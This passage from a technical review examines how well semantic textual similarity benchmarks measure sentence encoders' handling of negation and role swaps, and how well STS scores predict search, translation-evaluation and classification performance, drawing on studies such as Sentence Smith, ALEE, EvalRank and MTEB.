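The same four systems ranked the canoe pair above the pair about a cook, even though the two cook sentences mean the same thing. ECNU was a pair classifier, so encoding each sentence as one vector can't be the only cause of these mistakes.

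The goggles pair shows that negation does not necessarily make two sentences dissimilar on the STS scale. People gave it a 3, "roughly equivalent", presumably because the girl and the water are the same in both sentences. ITNLP-AiKF scored the pair 0.1, further from the human rating than DT Team's 4.8.

Recent encoders place negated sentences at about the same level of similarity as the raters did. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used a program to negate the first sentence of each STS-B pair, then checked whether encoders placed the original closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. The negation was closer 99% of the time for pairs rated 0 to 1, an almost even 52% for pairs rated 3 to 4, and 23% for pairs rated 4 to 5. A high similarity score between a sentence and its negation can therefore be about right by the STS standard but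 useless for checking facts.

### Why these errors hardly lower a correlation

Take a perfect ranking of n pairs and move one pair up past a fraction f of the list. That pair is now fn places too high, and each of the fn pairs it passed is one place too low. By the formula for Spearman's correlation, the result is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\left[(fn)^2 + fn\right]}{n(n^2-1)} \approx 1 - \frac{6f^2}{n}$$

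Suppose the canoe pair belongs 60% of the way down the list and a system puts it at the top. This mistake lowers a correlation of 100 by 0.9 points among the 250 English pairs of 2017, and by 0.16 points among the 1,379 test pairs of STS-B. If a system made the same mistake on 14 STS-B pairs, or 1% of the test set, its correlation could fall by only about two points.

STS-B also has few pairs that differ by a single small edit. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100. STS-B pairs averaged 56, while the minimal pairs they built for their test averaged 93.

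Researchers can find these errors by examining individual pairs. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) examines the five largest errors on each STS subset for methods based on word vectors. These include pairs that contain antonyms and pairs in which one sentence negates the other, all of which the methods scored as too similar. In 2017, the best English systems scored about 80% of pairs within one point of the human rating, which is enough for a high correlation regardless of their scores on the other 20%.

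### Editing the meaning instead of the words

Minimal-pair tests contain nothing but such cases. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, generate them with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", the node for biting has one link to the biter and another to the bitten. The method has four steps:

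1. A parser converts the sentence into an AMR graph.
2. A rule changes one thing in the graph, for example by swapping the snake and the tiger or by attaching a negation mark to the biting.
3. A language model turns the new graph back into a sentence, called a foil.
4. An entailment model compares the foil with the original, and the program keeps the foil only if the model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

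Each test item has three parts: an original s, a true paraphrase p and a foil f. An encoder passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the foil. Triplet accuracy is the share of items it passes:

$$\text{TACC} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,p,f)\in T} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos(s,p) > \cos(s,f)\right]$$

Here T is the set of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score 50%. This measure doesn't need a threshold or a human rating of how similar a sentence and its negation should be.

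Two annotators checked 200 of the foils and found that 98% to 100% differed in meaning from the original. The foils are less reliable as examples of a single change. For example, "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" became "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold", which the program counts as a role swap. An encoder can reject that foil because the names are garbled, without representing who did what.

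*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more than 275 languages by replacing the paraphrase with a human translation. The encoder must place the translation closer to the English original than to the English foil. For example, a Romansh translation of "The doctor believes the treatment works" should be closer to that sentence than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works".

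The table gives error rates in percent. The Sentence Smith figures are overall rates for 29 encoders. The ALEE figures are averages over 17 encoders on the part of the test built from FLORES-200, a set of 1,012 English sentences with translations into about 200 languages.

| Edit | Example | Sentence Smith | ALEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "earn more than David Cameron" → "earn less than David Cameron" | 31 | 20 |
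| Negation | "you need to get somebody" → "you don't need to get somebody" | 29 | 16 |
| Role swap | "The snake bites the tiger" → "The tiger bites the snake" | 21 | 21 |
| Removed detail | "is not known" → "was known" | 10 | not tested |
| Hypernym (a more general word) | "Penguins can't fly" → "Birds can't fly" | 9 | 21 |

Negation is one of the two hardest edits in Sentence Smith but the easiest in ALEE. It is also the easiest on average in ALEE's other two datasets.

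Sentence Smith's low error rate for hypernyms probably comes from its filter. Replacing a word with a more general one seldom produces a contradiction, so the few foils that pass the filter are likely to differ from the original in other ways too. ALEE's filter requires only that the meanings differ, and hypernyms in ALEE are about as hard as role swaps.

Larger encoders don't always score higher. The three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, an encoder built from a large language model, averaged 69%, 75% and 80% over ALEE's three datasets. LaBSE, a much smaller encoder from Google, scored 88%, but ALEE suits it because Google trained it to match sentences with their translations.

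Accuracy also falls when the text is longer. It was about 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

### Do these tests compare like with like?

Negating a sentence usually changes one or two words, while rephrasing it can change nearly all of them. A test that compares a negation with a free paraphrase therefore varies both the meaning and the amount of rewording. If an encoder places the negation closer to the original sentence, it may fail to capture negation, or it may capture both differences and give more weight to the larger change in wording.

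In one item from Sentence Smith, the foil shares far more words with the original than the true paraphrase does. The original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", and the foil adds only "don't", so their Jaccard overlap is 10/11, or 0.91. The true paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", with an overlap of 4/15, or 0.27. To get the item right, an encoder has to score the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the foil is.

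Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared short reversals with full, naturally written restatements of the same sentences. The reversals had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72 with the original, and the restatements 0.06. In all 180 cases (20 originals in nine encoder set-ups), the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement did. The restatement moved it between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far.

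He then wrote four versions of each original, so that meaning and wording varied independently. Here is a made-up example for "Close the valve before you start the pump", with the Jaccard overlap in brackets:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Shut the valve before you start the pump" (0.75) | "Don't run the pump until its valve is shut" (0.23) |
| Opposite meaning | "Open the valve before you start the pump" (0.75) | "Don't run the pump until its valve is open" (0.23) |

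The natural comparison sets the bottom left sentence against the top right one. A fair comparison stays within a column, where the overlap is the same. Frias made 36 such comparisons (nine set-ups, two sets of ten originals and two levels of overlap), and in 29 of them the reversal moved the vector more than the restatement did. **The usual finding that encoders are blind to negation therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the sentences they compare.**

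Matching pairs for word overlap can reverse a test's result. With unmatched pairs, the AUC for telling restatements from reversals was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and at most 0.04 in the others, so encoders placed almost every reversal closer to the original than almost every restatement. With matched pairs, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 on closely worded pairs.

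These results come from a small study with ten pairs per set in each cell of the design, labels assigned by one person, and only seven different encoders across the nine set-ups. Most of the individual AUC values could be due to chance, so the evidence that some encoders do well at matched overlap is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them.

The much larger Sentence Smith data show a similar effect. Li and colleagues built one set of items from paraphrases by ChatGPT, which have an average overlap of 0.40 with the originals, and another from PAWS paraphrases, which have an overlap of 0.90. These are the triplet accuracies in percent for some of the 29 encoders:

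| Encoder | ChatGPT paraphrases | PAWS paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 82.0 | 95.5 |
| ember-v1 | 76.0 | 96.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| cde-small-v1 | 57.2 | 88.4 |
| LaBSE | 55.3 | 97.3 |
| Komninos (averaged word vectors) | 32.6 | 91.4 |
| Average of all 29 | 58.3 | 91.9 |

The same program produces the foils in both sets, but encoders fail on 42% of the items when the paraphrase uses different words and on 8% when it uses nearly the same ones. The PAWS items are not a good test either, because the Komninos model passes 91% of them even though it cannot represent word order. This is probably because the parser and generator change more words than the PAWS paraphrases do, so the foil is often less similar to the original than the paraphrase is, in wording as well as in meaning.

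ALEE comes closer to a fair comparison because it compares the original and the foil each with the same translation, so a paraphrase's rewording doesn't affect the result. This probably explains why negation looks so much easier in ALEE. However, errors the generator introduces into the foil can still help the encoder, because the original is always a natural sentence and the foil sometimes isn't.

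The unmatched results will still matter more to some users. A search engine has to rank whatever people wrote, and people often reverse a statement with one word but restate it with many. An encoder that gives "don't" less weight than eleven unshared words is therefore flawed for search. But the unmatched tests measure how heavily an encoder weighs negation against rewording, so they cannot show that the vector contains no information about negation.

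### Adding one word of each kind

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, control the size of the edit more simply, by inserting a single word at a random place in a sentence. One version gets "not" and another gets an article, "a" or "the", which should hardly change the meaning. They then measure each version's cosine similarity to the original and plot the distribution for each kind of insertion, calling the two plots Concept Separation Curves.

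The measure is the area that the curves share. If g and h are the two distributions, each scaled to add up to 1, then

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(g_i, h_i)$$

An overlap of 0 means that the two kinds of insertion always have different effects, and 1 means that their effects are indistinguishable. The short Dutch texts in the table are descriptions of job skills, such as "giving orders":

| Model | Short Dutch texts | Short English web texts | English web texts of all lengths |
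|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch BERT) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| FastText (English word vectors) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GroNLP, which was not built for English, separates the two almost perfectly in Dutch but poorly in English. LaBSE does best in English, but its overlap rises from 0.36 to 0.56 when longer texts are included. As in ALEE, a small change has less effect in a longer text.

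A low overlap does not prove that a model represents negation. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, beats FastText on all three sets although it has no information about meaning. It separates the curves because "not" and "the" differ in frequency. The overlap also doesn't show which added word moves a sentence further from the original. With FastText on the Dutch texts, sentences with an added "not" stayed closer to the original than those with an added article.

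The MPNet result is hard to believe. Some of its cosines were close to −1, which would mean that adding one article can nearly reverse a vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model responds to word position rather than meaning. An error in the set-up seems at least as likely, since all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder built on MPNet, was among the better models in Sentence Smith.

### Making encoders more sensitive to negation

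Cao's work gives more direct evidence that the vectors contain information about negation. He left the encoders unchanged and only gave some dimensions of their vectors more weight. The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term for each dimension k:

$$c_k(u,v) = \frac{u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For each training item, Cao takes this term for the original and its paraphrase and subtracts the term for the original and its negation. The average difference, m, is large for dimensions that help to tell the two apart. After dividing all the averages by the largest one, he sets the weights to

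$$w_k = \frac{e^{a m_k}}{\sum_i e^{a m_i}}$$

and multiplies every vector by them. The constant a controls how far the weights depart from equality.

He tested eight recent encoders on two tasks. The first takes a sentence from a highly rated STS-B pair and has the encoder choose between the sentence's partner and the sentence's negation. Weighting raised the average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with STS-B ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7.

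The second task, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms. In a made-up example, the right match for "The road is safe" is "The road is not dangerous", and the wrong ones are "The road is not safe" and "The road is dangerous". The right match is two edits from the original and each wrong one is only one edit away, so word overlap again favors the wrong choices. Weights learned from just 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7%, where chance is 33.3%. Reweighting adds no information to the vectors, so they must already have contained much of the difference, but it had too little influence on the cosine.

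Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, retrained an encoder instead. They used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. The negations vary in form: for a sentence about a flying plane, one says it is "not flying" and another says it is "grounded". A hedged version adds doubt, as in "is reportedly flying". Training pulls each original q toward a hedged version h and pushes it away from the negated versions n by reducing the loss

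$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,h)}}{e^{\cos(q,h)} + \sum_j e^{\cos(q,n_j)}}$$

Before training, all-mpnet-base-v2 gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterward the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. The benchmark scores changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search with contrasting queries) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
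| ExcluIR (search with exclusions) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT (similarity, with many negations) | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual (edited medical statements) | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| STS tasks in MTEB | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Retrieval tasks in MTEB | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Classification tasks in MTEB | 65.1 | 69.7 |

Each NevIR item has two queries with opposite requirements and two documents, and a model must rank the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original encoder was well below chance. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores nothing for the item.

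The retrained encoder handles negation much better but has a lower STS score. Choosing between the two by STS score would therefore favor the original encoder, which does worse than chance on NevIR. Some of the drop in STS score may be ordinary forgetting, which often follows training on a narrow set of examples, but the type of training data also mattered. In a smaller comparison, adding only the new negated sentences lowered the STS score from 84.9 to 78.4, while adding only the new hedged sentences lowered it to 83.6.

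### How closely do the two kinds of score agree?

Cao's results allow a direct check, because he measured STS and negation on the same ten encoders before any reweighting. The STS-B column is Pearson's correlation times 100, and the others are accuracies in percent:

| Encoder | STS-B | Simple negation | SemAntoNeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 65.8 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
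| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 47.1 |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 86.8 | 73.8 | 35.3 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 86.8 | 75.1 | 53.7 |
| e5-base-v2 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 54.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 86.4 | 71.5 | 31.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 86.3 | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 85.3 | 76.4 | 68.9 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 53.6 |

The Spearman correlation between STS-B scores and simple negation scores is 0.54. The three encoders with the best STS-B scores are also the best three at simple negation, in the same order. Among the other encoders, the relationship disappears. The correlation between STS-B and SemAntoNeg scores is 0.08, and the best encoder on SemAntoNeg has the second-lowest STS-B score.

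With only ten encoders, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so even 0.54 is uncertain. The STS-B scores also span just four points. Including weak encoders would make the link look stronger, because they would probably do badly on both tests. But people usually choose among encoders with similar STS scores, and the score helps little with that choice.

Li and colleagues compared a wider range of models. Across their 29 encoders, the correlation between the Sentence Smith and MTEB rankings is also 0.54, which is unlikely to be chance with that many models. But MTEB covers much more than STS, so this is only indirect evidence. Some encoders also rank very differently on the two benchmarks. For example, cde-small-v1 ranks first on MTEB and 19th on Sentence Smith, while sentence-t5-large ranks 16th on MTEB and first on Sentence Smith.

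No single minimal-pair score can serve as the standard. The two halves of Sentence Smith use the same editing program and the same encoders, yet their rankings of the models have a correlation of only 0.35. LaBSE ranks first with the PAWS paraphrases and 20th with those from ChatGPT. Since two versions of one test produce such different rankings, an STS score can hardly predict "sensitivity to meaning" well.

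For swapped roles the evidence is thinner still, since none of these comparisons isolates them. The closest is the set of seven encoders tested on Chinese STS-B and PAWS-X, whose scores have a correlation of about 0.2. **A high STS score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder handles simple negation, and close to no evidence that it handles negation combined with antonyms or a change in who does what.**

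An encoder's training data is a better guide than its STS score to whether it notices negation. Chiang and colleagues compared 60 encoders on sentences they had altered by negating them or by replacing one word with a synonym, an antonym or a typing error. Encoders with average STS scores within 0.2 points of each other sometimes behaved very differently. Encoders trained only on questions and answers gave a sentence and its negation high similarity, which makes sense because "yes" and "no" can both answer the same question. Nearly all encoders trained on paraphrases and inference data, where a contradiction counts as a mismatch, clearly distinguished the two.

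A large mixture of training data can dilute the effect of inference data. One group of encoders was trained on 1.17 billion pairs, of which 0.24% were inference data. Most of these encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a copy with one word replaced by a synonym. Chiang and colleagues changed about one word in both cases, so the difference in rewording that Frias describes cannot explain this result.

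## Do STS scores predict which encoder works best in an application?

The hope that STS would serve many applications rests on the assumption that an encoder that rates sentence pairs as people do should also do well at search, judging translations and other tasks that need similarity. There was some early support for this in 2018, when the best system in a shared task on scoring machine translations used encoders that had done well on STS.

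In larger comparisons, STS scores predict search performance fairly well among encoders with similar training, but badly when some of the encoders were trained for search and others weren't.

### Judging translations and finding passages

*Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?* (Abe, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) tests 23 similarity methods on STS-B and two applications. The first is machine translation evaluation, where a method scores a machine translation into English by comparing it with a human translation, and the scores should match people's ratings of the machine translation. The second is passage retrieval, where a method reorders 1,000 passages for each query in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, to put the relevant ones first.

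The methods' STS scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with their results at judging translations (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.70) and 0.83 with their results at finding passages (about 0.61 to 0.93). These intervals are wide because there were so few methods, only 21 for the passages.

Some methods ranked in the opposite order on STS-B and on translations. A Sentence-BERT encoder built on MPNet had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the STS-B ratings, compared with 0.55 for BERTScore. On translations, BERTScore had the higher correlation, 0.76 to 0.66.

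Six of the 23 methods, however, are versions of BERTScore, which is not a sentence encoder. BERTScore matches each word fragment in one sentence with the most similar fragment in the other, so it can detect a small difference that hardly changes a whole-sentence vector. The 0.40 therefore partly reflects a difference between two kinds of method, and it may understate how well STS ranks encoders when only encoders are compared.

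### Length, vocabulary and fine distinctions

Abe and colleagues looked for the cause in three differences between STS-B and the applications. One is sentence length, which averages 11 words in STS, 23 in the translations and 66 in the MS MARCO passages. The researchers drew subsets of the translation pairs with average lengths from 12 to 33 words, and the correlation with STS fell as the sentences got longer. They found no trend for passages.

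Vocabulary was the next candidate. For each pair they calculated the share of its words that also occur in STS-B, then compared the 100 pairs with the highest share and the 100 with the lowest:

| Part of STS-B | Application | Correlation, unfamiliar words | Correlation, familiar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Passages | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| All | Translations | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| News | Translations | 0.37 | 0.44 |
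| Forums | Translations | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Captions | Translations | 0.18 | 0.05 |

STS-B scores predicted encoders' results on passages better when the sentence pairs used familiar words. For translation, familiar words made no difference across STS-B as a whole, but splitting the pairs by genre showed that they made caption scores less predictive. Caption pairs make up 38% of STS-B and hardly predict translation results at all.

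STS scores correlate twice as strongly with results on the passages as with results on the translations. Neither length nor vocabulary can explain the difference, since the passages are longer than the translations and share slightly less of their vocabulary with STS-B (84% against 88%).

The remaining explanation does fit that contrast, because search mostly requires a coarse distinction between relevant and irrelevant text, while judging translations requires fine distinctions among sentences that nearly all resemble the reference. Human raters gave "Fresh fruit is cheap dried fruit instead" one of the lower ratings as a translation of "Fresh fruit was replaced with cheaper dried fruit", but SimCSE gave the two sentences a similarity of 0.82.

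To test this, Abe and colleagues split STS-B into bands by human score. Only the bands from 3 to 5 predicted the translation results well, and the lowest bands had almost no correlation with them or a negative one. They conclude that STS is too coarse at the top of its scale. The result is at least as consistent with the top of the scale being informative and the many dissimilar pairs obscuring its signal. The pattern is fragile, because it didn't hold within the news pairs, where the only strong correlation was a negative one in the middle band. Abe and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

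### Six encoders and a correlation of −0.66

Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, turned to classification with frozen vectors. They introduce the problem with a table of six encoders, scored on STS-B and on SST2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Encoder | STS-B | Rank | SST2 | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 47.95 | 4 | 79.52 | 6 | 4 |
| InferSent | 70.94 | 3 | 83.91 | 3 | 0 |
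| BERT, first vector only | 20.29 | 6 | 86.99 | 1 | 25 |
| BERT, average | 47.29 | 5 | 85.17 | 2 | 9 |
| BERT-flow | 71.76 | 2 | 80.67 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-whitening | 71.79 | 1 | 80.23 | 5 | 16 |

The squared rank differences add up to 58, so the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 58}{6 \times 35} = -0.66$$

The encoder with the worst STS-B score is the best at sentiment, and the one with the best STS-B score is second to last at it. But two unrelated rankings of six items give a correlation at least this far from zero about 18% of the time. Four of the six rows also use the same BERT model, with its vectors combined or adjusted in different ways. Without the row for BERT's first vector, the correlation is −0.40.

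The table shows that a large gain on STS can come with a loss elsewhere, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Across all 67 encoders in the same paper, STS-B and SST2 scores have a positive correlation of 0.40.

### A different score from the same ratings

Wang, Kuo and Li compared the STS scores of 67 encoders, 38 based on word vectors and 29 neural networks, with the encoders' accuracy on eight classification tasks. They made the same comparison for EvalRank, a measure they propose as a replacement for STS.

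EvalRank turns similarity into a search problem. It takes the top quarter of pairs by human rating from STS-B and STR-2022 and ignores the rest. For each pair, the encoder has to find the second sentence among about 25,000 others, given the first. If the correct sentence for pair i comes out at position rank<sub>i</sub>, the score over m pairs is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

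If an encoder ranks the correct sentence first, second and tenth in three searches, it scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3 = 0.53. An error in ranking dissimilar sentences lowers the score only if it puts one of them ahead of the correct sentence.

These are the correlations with classification accuracy, averaged over the eight tasks. The last column leaves out the 33 encoders whose vectors Wang, Kuo and Li had adjusted after training:

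| Measure | All 67 encoders | 34 unadjusted encoders |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| STS 2016 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| STR-2022 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| EvalRank | 0.73 | 0.82 |

EvalRank predicts SST2 results much better than the usual STS score, even when the ratings come from the same dataset. With pairs from STS-B alone, its correlation with SST2 results is 0.73, compared with 0.40 for the usual score. With pairs from STR-2022 alone, the correlation is 0.80, compared with −0.16. The weakness therefore lies partly in how researchers turn the ratings into a score.

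It is much less clear whether EvalRank predicts anything besides classification. Five of the eight tasks are about sentiment or opinion, and none is a search task, although EvalRank is itself set up as one. BERT's averaged vectors score 68.0 on EvalRank and GloVe's score 61.0. But in the search tests that Muennighoff and colleagues ran for MTEB, GloVe scored 21.6 and BERT, averaged slightly differently, scored only 10.6. Plain STS also ranks GloVe above BERT.

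### Why whitening raises STS scores

The adjusted encoders lower the correlations because the adjustment helps STS almost every time and classification much less often. Whitening, the best-known method, replaces each vector x with

$$\tilde{x} = (x - \mu)\,W$$

where μ is the average vector and W is a matrix chosen so that all dimensions of the new vectors vary equally and independently. BERT's vectors mostly point in similar directions, which leaves little room for cosine similarity to tell sentences apart. Whitening spreads them out.

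In the six-encoder table, BERT-whitening scores 24.5 points above BERT's average on STS-B and 4.9 points below it on SST2. Wang, Kuo and Li made the same comparison for every encoder they could adjust with whitening or a related method. The adjusted version scored higher on STS-B in every case. The original scored higher in 88% of cases on SST2, 97% on the opinion task MPQA, and 55% on customer reviews.

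Two details support their conclusion that such methods are overfitted to the similarity test. The improvement came mainly from pairs with human scores between 0 and 2, which matter least in most applications. It also depended on comparing vectors by cosine similarity. When they used straight-line distance instead, BERT-whitening fell from third to last among five encoders, behind plain BERT.

The classification results are weaker support than they look, though. A linear classifier adds up the dimensions of a vector with weights w and a constant b. If W has an inverse, a classifier on the whitened vectors can produce exactly the same output with different weights:

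$$xw + b = \tilde{x}\,(W^{-1}w) + (b + \mu w)$$

Whitening therefore gives such a classifier no information it could not already use. It can only make learning easier or harder, so a classification test was unlikely to show much benefit. A task that ranks sentences by cosine similarity is a fairer test, and the evidence there is mixed. On EvalRank, whitening lowered BERT's score from 68.0 to 66.6. With whitening, BERT ranked the right sentence first less often (46.5% of the time, down from 51.7%) but in the top three more often (84.2%, up from 81.9%).

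### Different tasks punish different mistakes

In *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity* (2016), Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych argued that researchers should choose the evaluation measure to fit the task, because applications differ in how finely they need to grade similarity. Muennighoff and colleagues cite the paper for their choice of Spearman's correlation as MTEB's main STS measure.

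Two encoders with the same STS correlation can suit different tasks. In a made-up example, six pairs have human scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One encoder orders the top three correctly but reverses the bottom three. Another reverses the top three but orders the bottom three correctly. Both have a Spearman correlation of 0.77. If the task is to find duplicates, defined as pairs scored 4 or 5, the first encoder has an average precision of 1 and the second only 0.58. The second is better for separating loosely related texts from unrelated ones.

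Average precision suits duplicate detection, and mean reciprocal rank suits a search for one right answer. Abe and colleagues point out that choosing a better measure still assumes that systems built for STS are useful in the application at all.

### Training for search, training for similarity

Results from OpenAI's 2022 encoders cast doubt on whether STS scores predict which encoder works best in an application. Neelakantan and colleagues trained the encoders on neighboring pieces of text from the internet. As they trained one with 1.2 billion parameters, its search and classification results improved while its STS results got worse. They gave search and classification more weight when choosing which version to keep, so the low STS scores they published partly reflect that choice.

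The largest model averaged 71.1 on the STS sets of 2012 to 2016, below SimCSE's 79.8, but it beat BM25, a standard keyword formula, on MS MARCO (22.7 to 18.4). Within the same paper, however, both scores rose with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the STS average rose from 65.9 to 71.1 and the MS MARCO score from 19.9 to 22.7. Training longer on this data improved one score but lowered the other.

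MTEB's results allow a cleaner test, because they include models that differ mainly in the data used for the last stage of training. One version of each trained on natural language inference data and the other on MS MARCO:

| Model | STS, inference data | STS, search data | Retrieval, inference data | Retrieval, search data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPT, 125 million parameters | 74.7 | 73.4 | 20.9 | 37.0 |
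| SGPT, 5.8 billion parameters | 80.5 | 78.1 | 32.3 | 50.3 |
| T5, base size | 81.1 | 77.1 | 33.6 | 44.7 |
| T5, largest size | 82.6 | 78.4 | 42.2 | 48.5 |

The retrieval score is nDCG@10, which is calculated from the first ten results for each query. A relevant document at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The score is the total divided by the best possible total, multiplied here by 100.

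Choosing by STS score gives the wrong version for search in all four rows. The version trained on inference data scores 1 to 4 points higher on STS, but the version trained on search data scores 6 to 18 points higher on retrieval.

A likely reason is that STS compares two texts of the same kind, while search compares a short query with a long passage that may answer it in different words. Baidya gives this explanation for his results on four search datasets. LaBSE and a multilingual MPNet, both trained for sentence similarity, had average nDCG@10 scores of 18.8 and 24.3. Multilingual E5, which was trained for retrieval, scored 54.6, and a commercial model scored 63.8.

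### Correlations between task categories

Both MTEB and a 2026 successor publish average scores by category, so it is possible to calculate how well STS predicts each of the others. The successor is a set of 37 smaller tasks that El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, used to compare 26 encoders with ten large language models. These are Spearman correlations with the encoders' STS averages:

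| Category | 2022, all 31 | 2022, the 26 with STS above 70 | 2026, all 26 | 2026, the 24 with STS above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Clustering | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Pair classification | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Reranking | 0.63 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Retrieval | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

(Clustering means grouping texts by topic, and reranking means reordering a short list of search results.)

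Among 31 encoders compared in 2022, STS scores correlated with retrieval scores only because five weak encoders did badly on both. There was no correlation among the other 26. The clearest example is supervised SimCSE, which beat GloVe by 17 points on STS but by only 0.2 points on retrieval.

This seems to contradict the 0.83 that Abe and colleagues found for passages, but the mixture of encoders explains the difference. Eleven of the 31 encoders in MTEB's table were built mainly for search. Among these, the correlation between STS and retrieval is 0.86. Among the other 20 it is 0.81. Put together, the two groups give 0.41, because the search encoders do much better at retrieval than their STS scores suggest. Few of the methods that Abe and colleagues tested had trained for search, so their sample resembled the group of 20. **STS is a reasonable guide to search among encoders with similar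 training, and a poor one for choosing between kinds of training.**

Retrieval was the category that STS scores predicted worst in 2022 and best in 2026. One plausible reason is that developers now train the same encoder for many tasks at once, so fewer encoders rank high on one task and low on others. Many of the 26 encoders also belong to a few families, in which the larger model tends to be better at every task. The 2026 retrieval tasks are unusually small, with 82 to 415 documents each, so the 0.74 may not hold for a search through millions of documents.

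STS scores predict performance less well among the top encoders, which are the ones most buyers choose between. Among the ten best encoders overall in 2026, STS and retrieval scores correlate at 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with only ten encoders. A shortlist based on STS would have excluded SFR-2, which has the lowest STS score of the ten (77.9) but ranks first of all 26 encoders in both classification and clustering.

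STS also misses the main difference between encoders and language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which El Assadi and colleagues simply asked to rate each pair, scored 88.5 on STS, and the best encoder scored 88.8. On retrieval, with every document in its prompt, Gemini led by 64.5 to 56.0. (The lead is significant taken alone but not after a correction for testing five categories.)

Other summary scores also predict some tasks better than others. *When is an Embedding Model More Promising than Another?* (2024) ranks encoders by how much information their vectors carry about other encoders' vectors. The ranking correlated positively with results in every task category, but more strongly for classification than for STS, clustering or reranking. Some researchers now report the categories side by side. *ReverseEOL*, for example, adds 32 MTEB datasets in five other categories to its STS results. Baidya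 advises starting with the task, then considering speed, document length and how much the wording of queries and documents differs.

### A cheap check for a broken encoder

Wang, Kuo and Li criticize STS but would keep it as a measure of how closely an encoder matches human perception. STS is also practical because it is quick to run. At the speed Reimers and Gurevych measured in 2019, an encoder can process the whole STS-B test set in about a second and a half. Encoding the more than four million passages of MS MARCO would take over half an hour, before any search begins.

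Running STS-B first would have warned a developer within seconds about two of the 26 encoders in the 2026 results. E5-Mistral-7B and GritLM-7B had STS averages of 49.8 and 55.1, while the other 24 were between 77 and 89. The same two were also the worst at retrieval, with scores of 20.6 and 6.1, and no other encoder scored below 35. E5-Mistral's similarity scores correlated negatively with human ratings on one multilingual set. But it had the best Chinese STS-B score of the seven in the *Conan-Embedding-v2* comparison, so a mistake in the set-up, such as the wrong pooling step, is a more likely cause than a bad model.

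STS scores can rule out weak encoders for retrieval but can't identify the best ones. In MTEB's 2022 table, every encoder with an STS average below 65 scored under 22 on retrieval, while those above 78 scored anywhere from 18 to 50. A very low STS score is a warning only for uses that compare vectors directly. BERT's first vector scored 20.3 on STS-B, but with a trained classifier on top it was the best of the six at sentiment classification.

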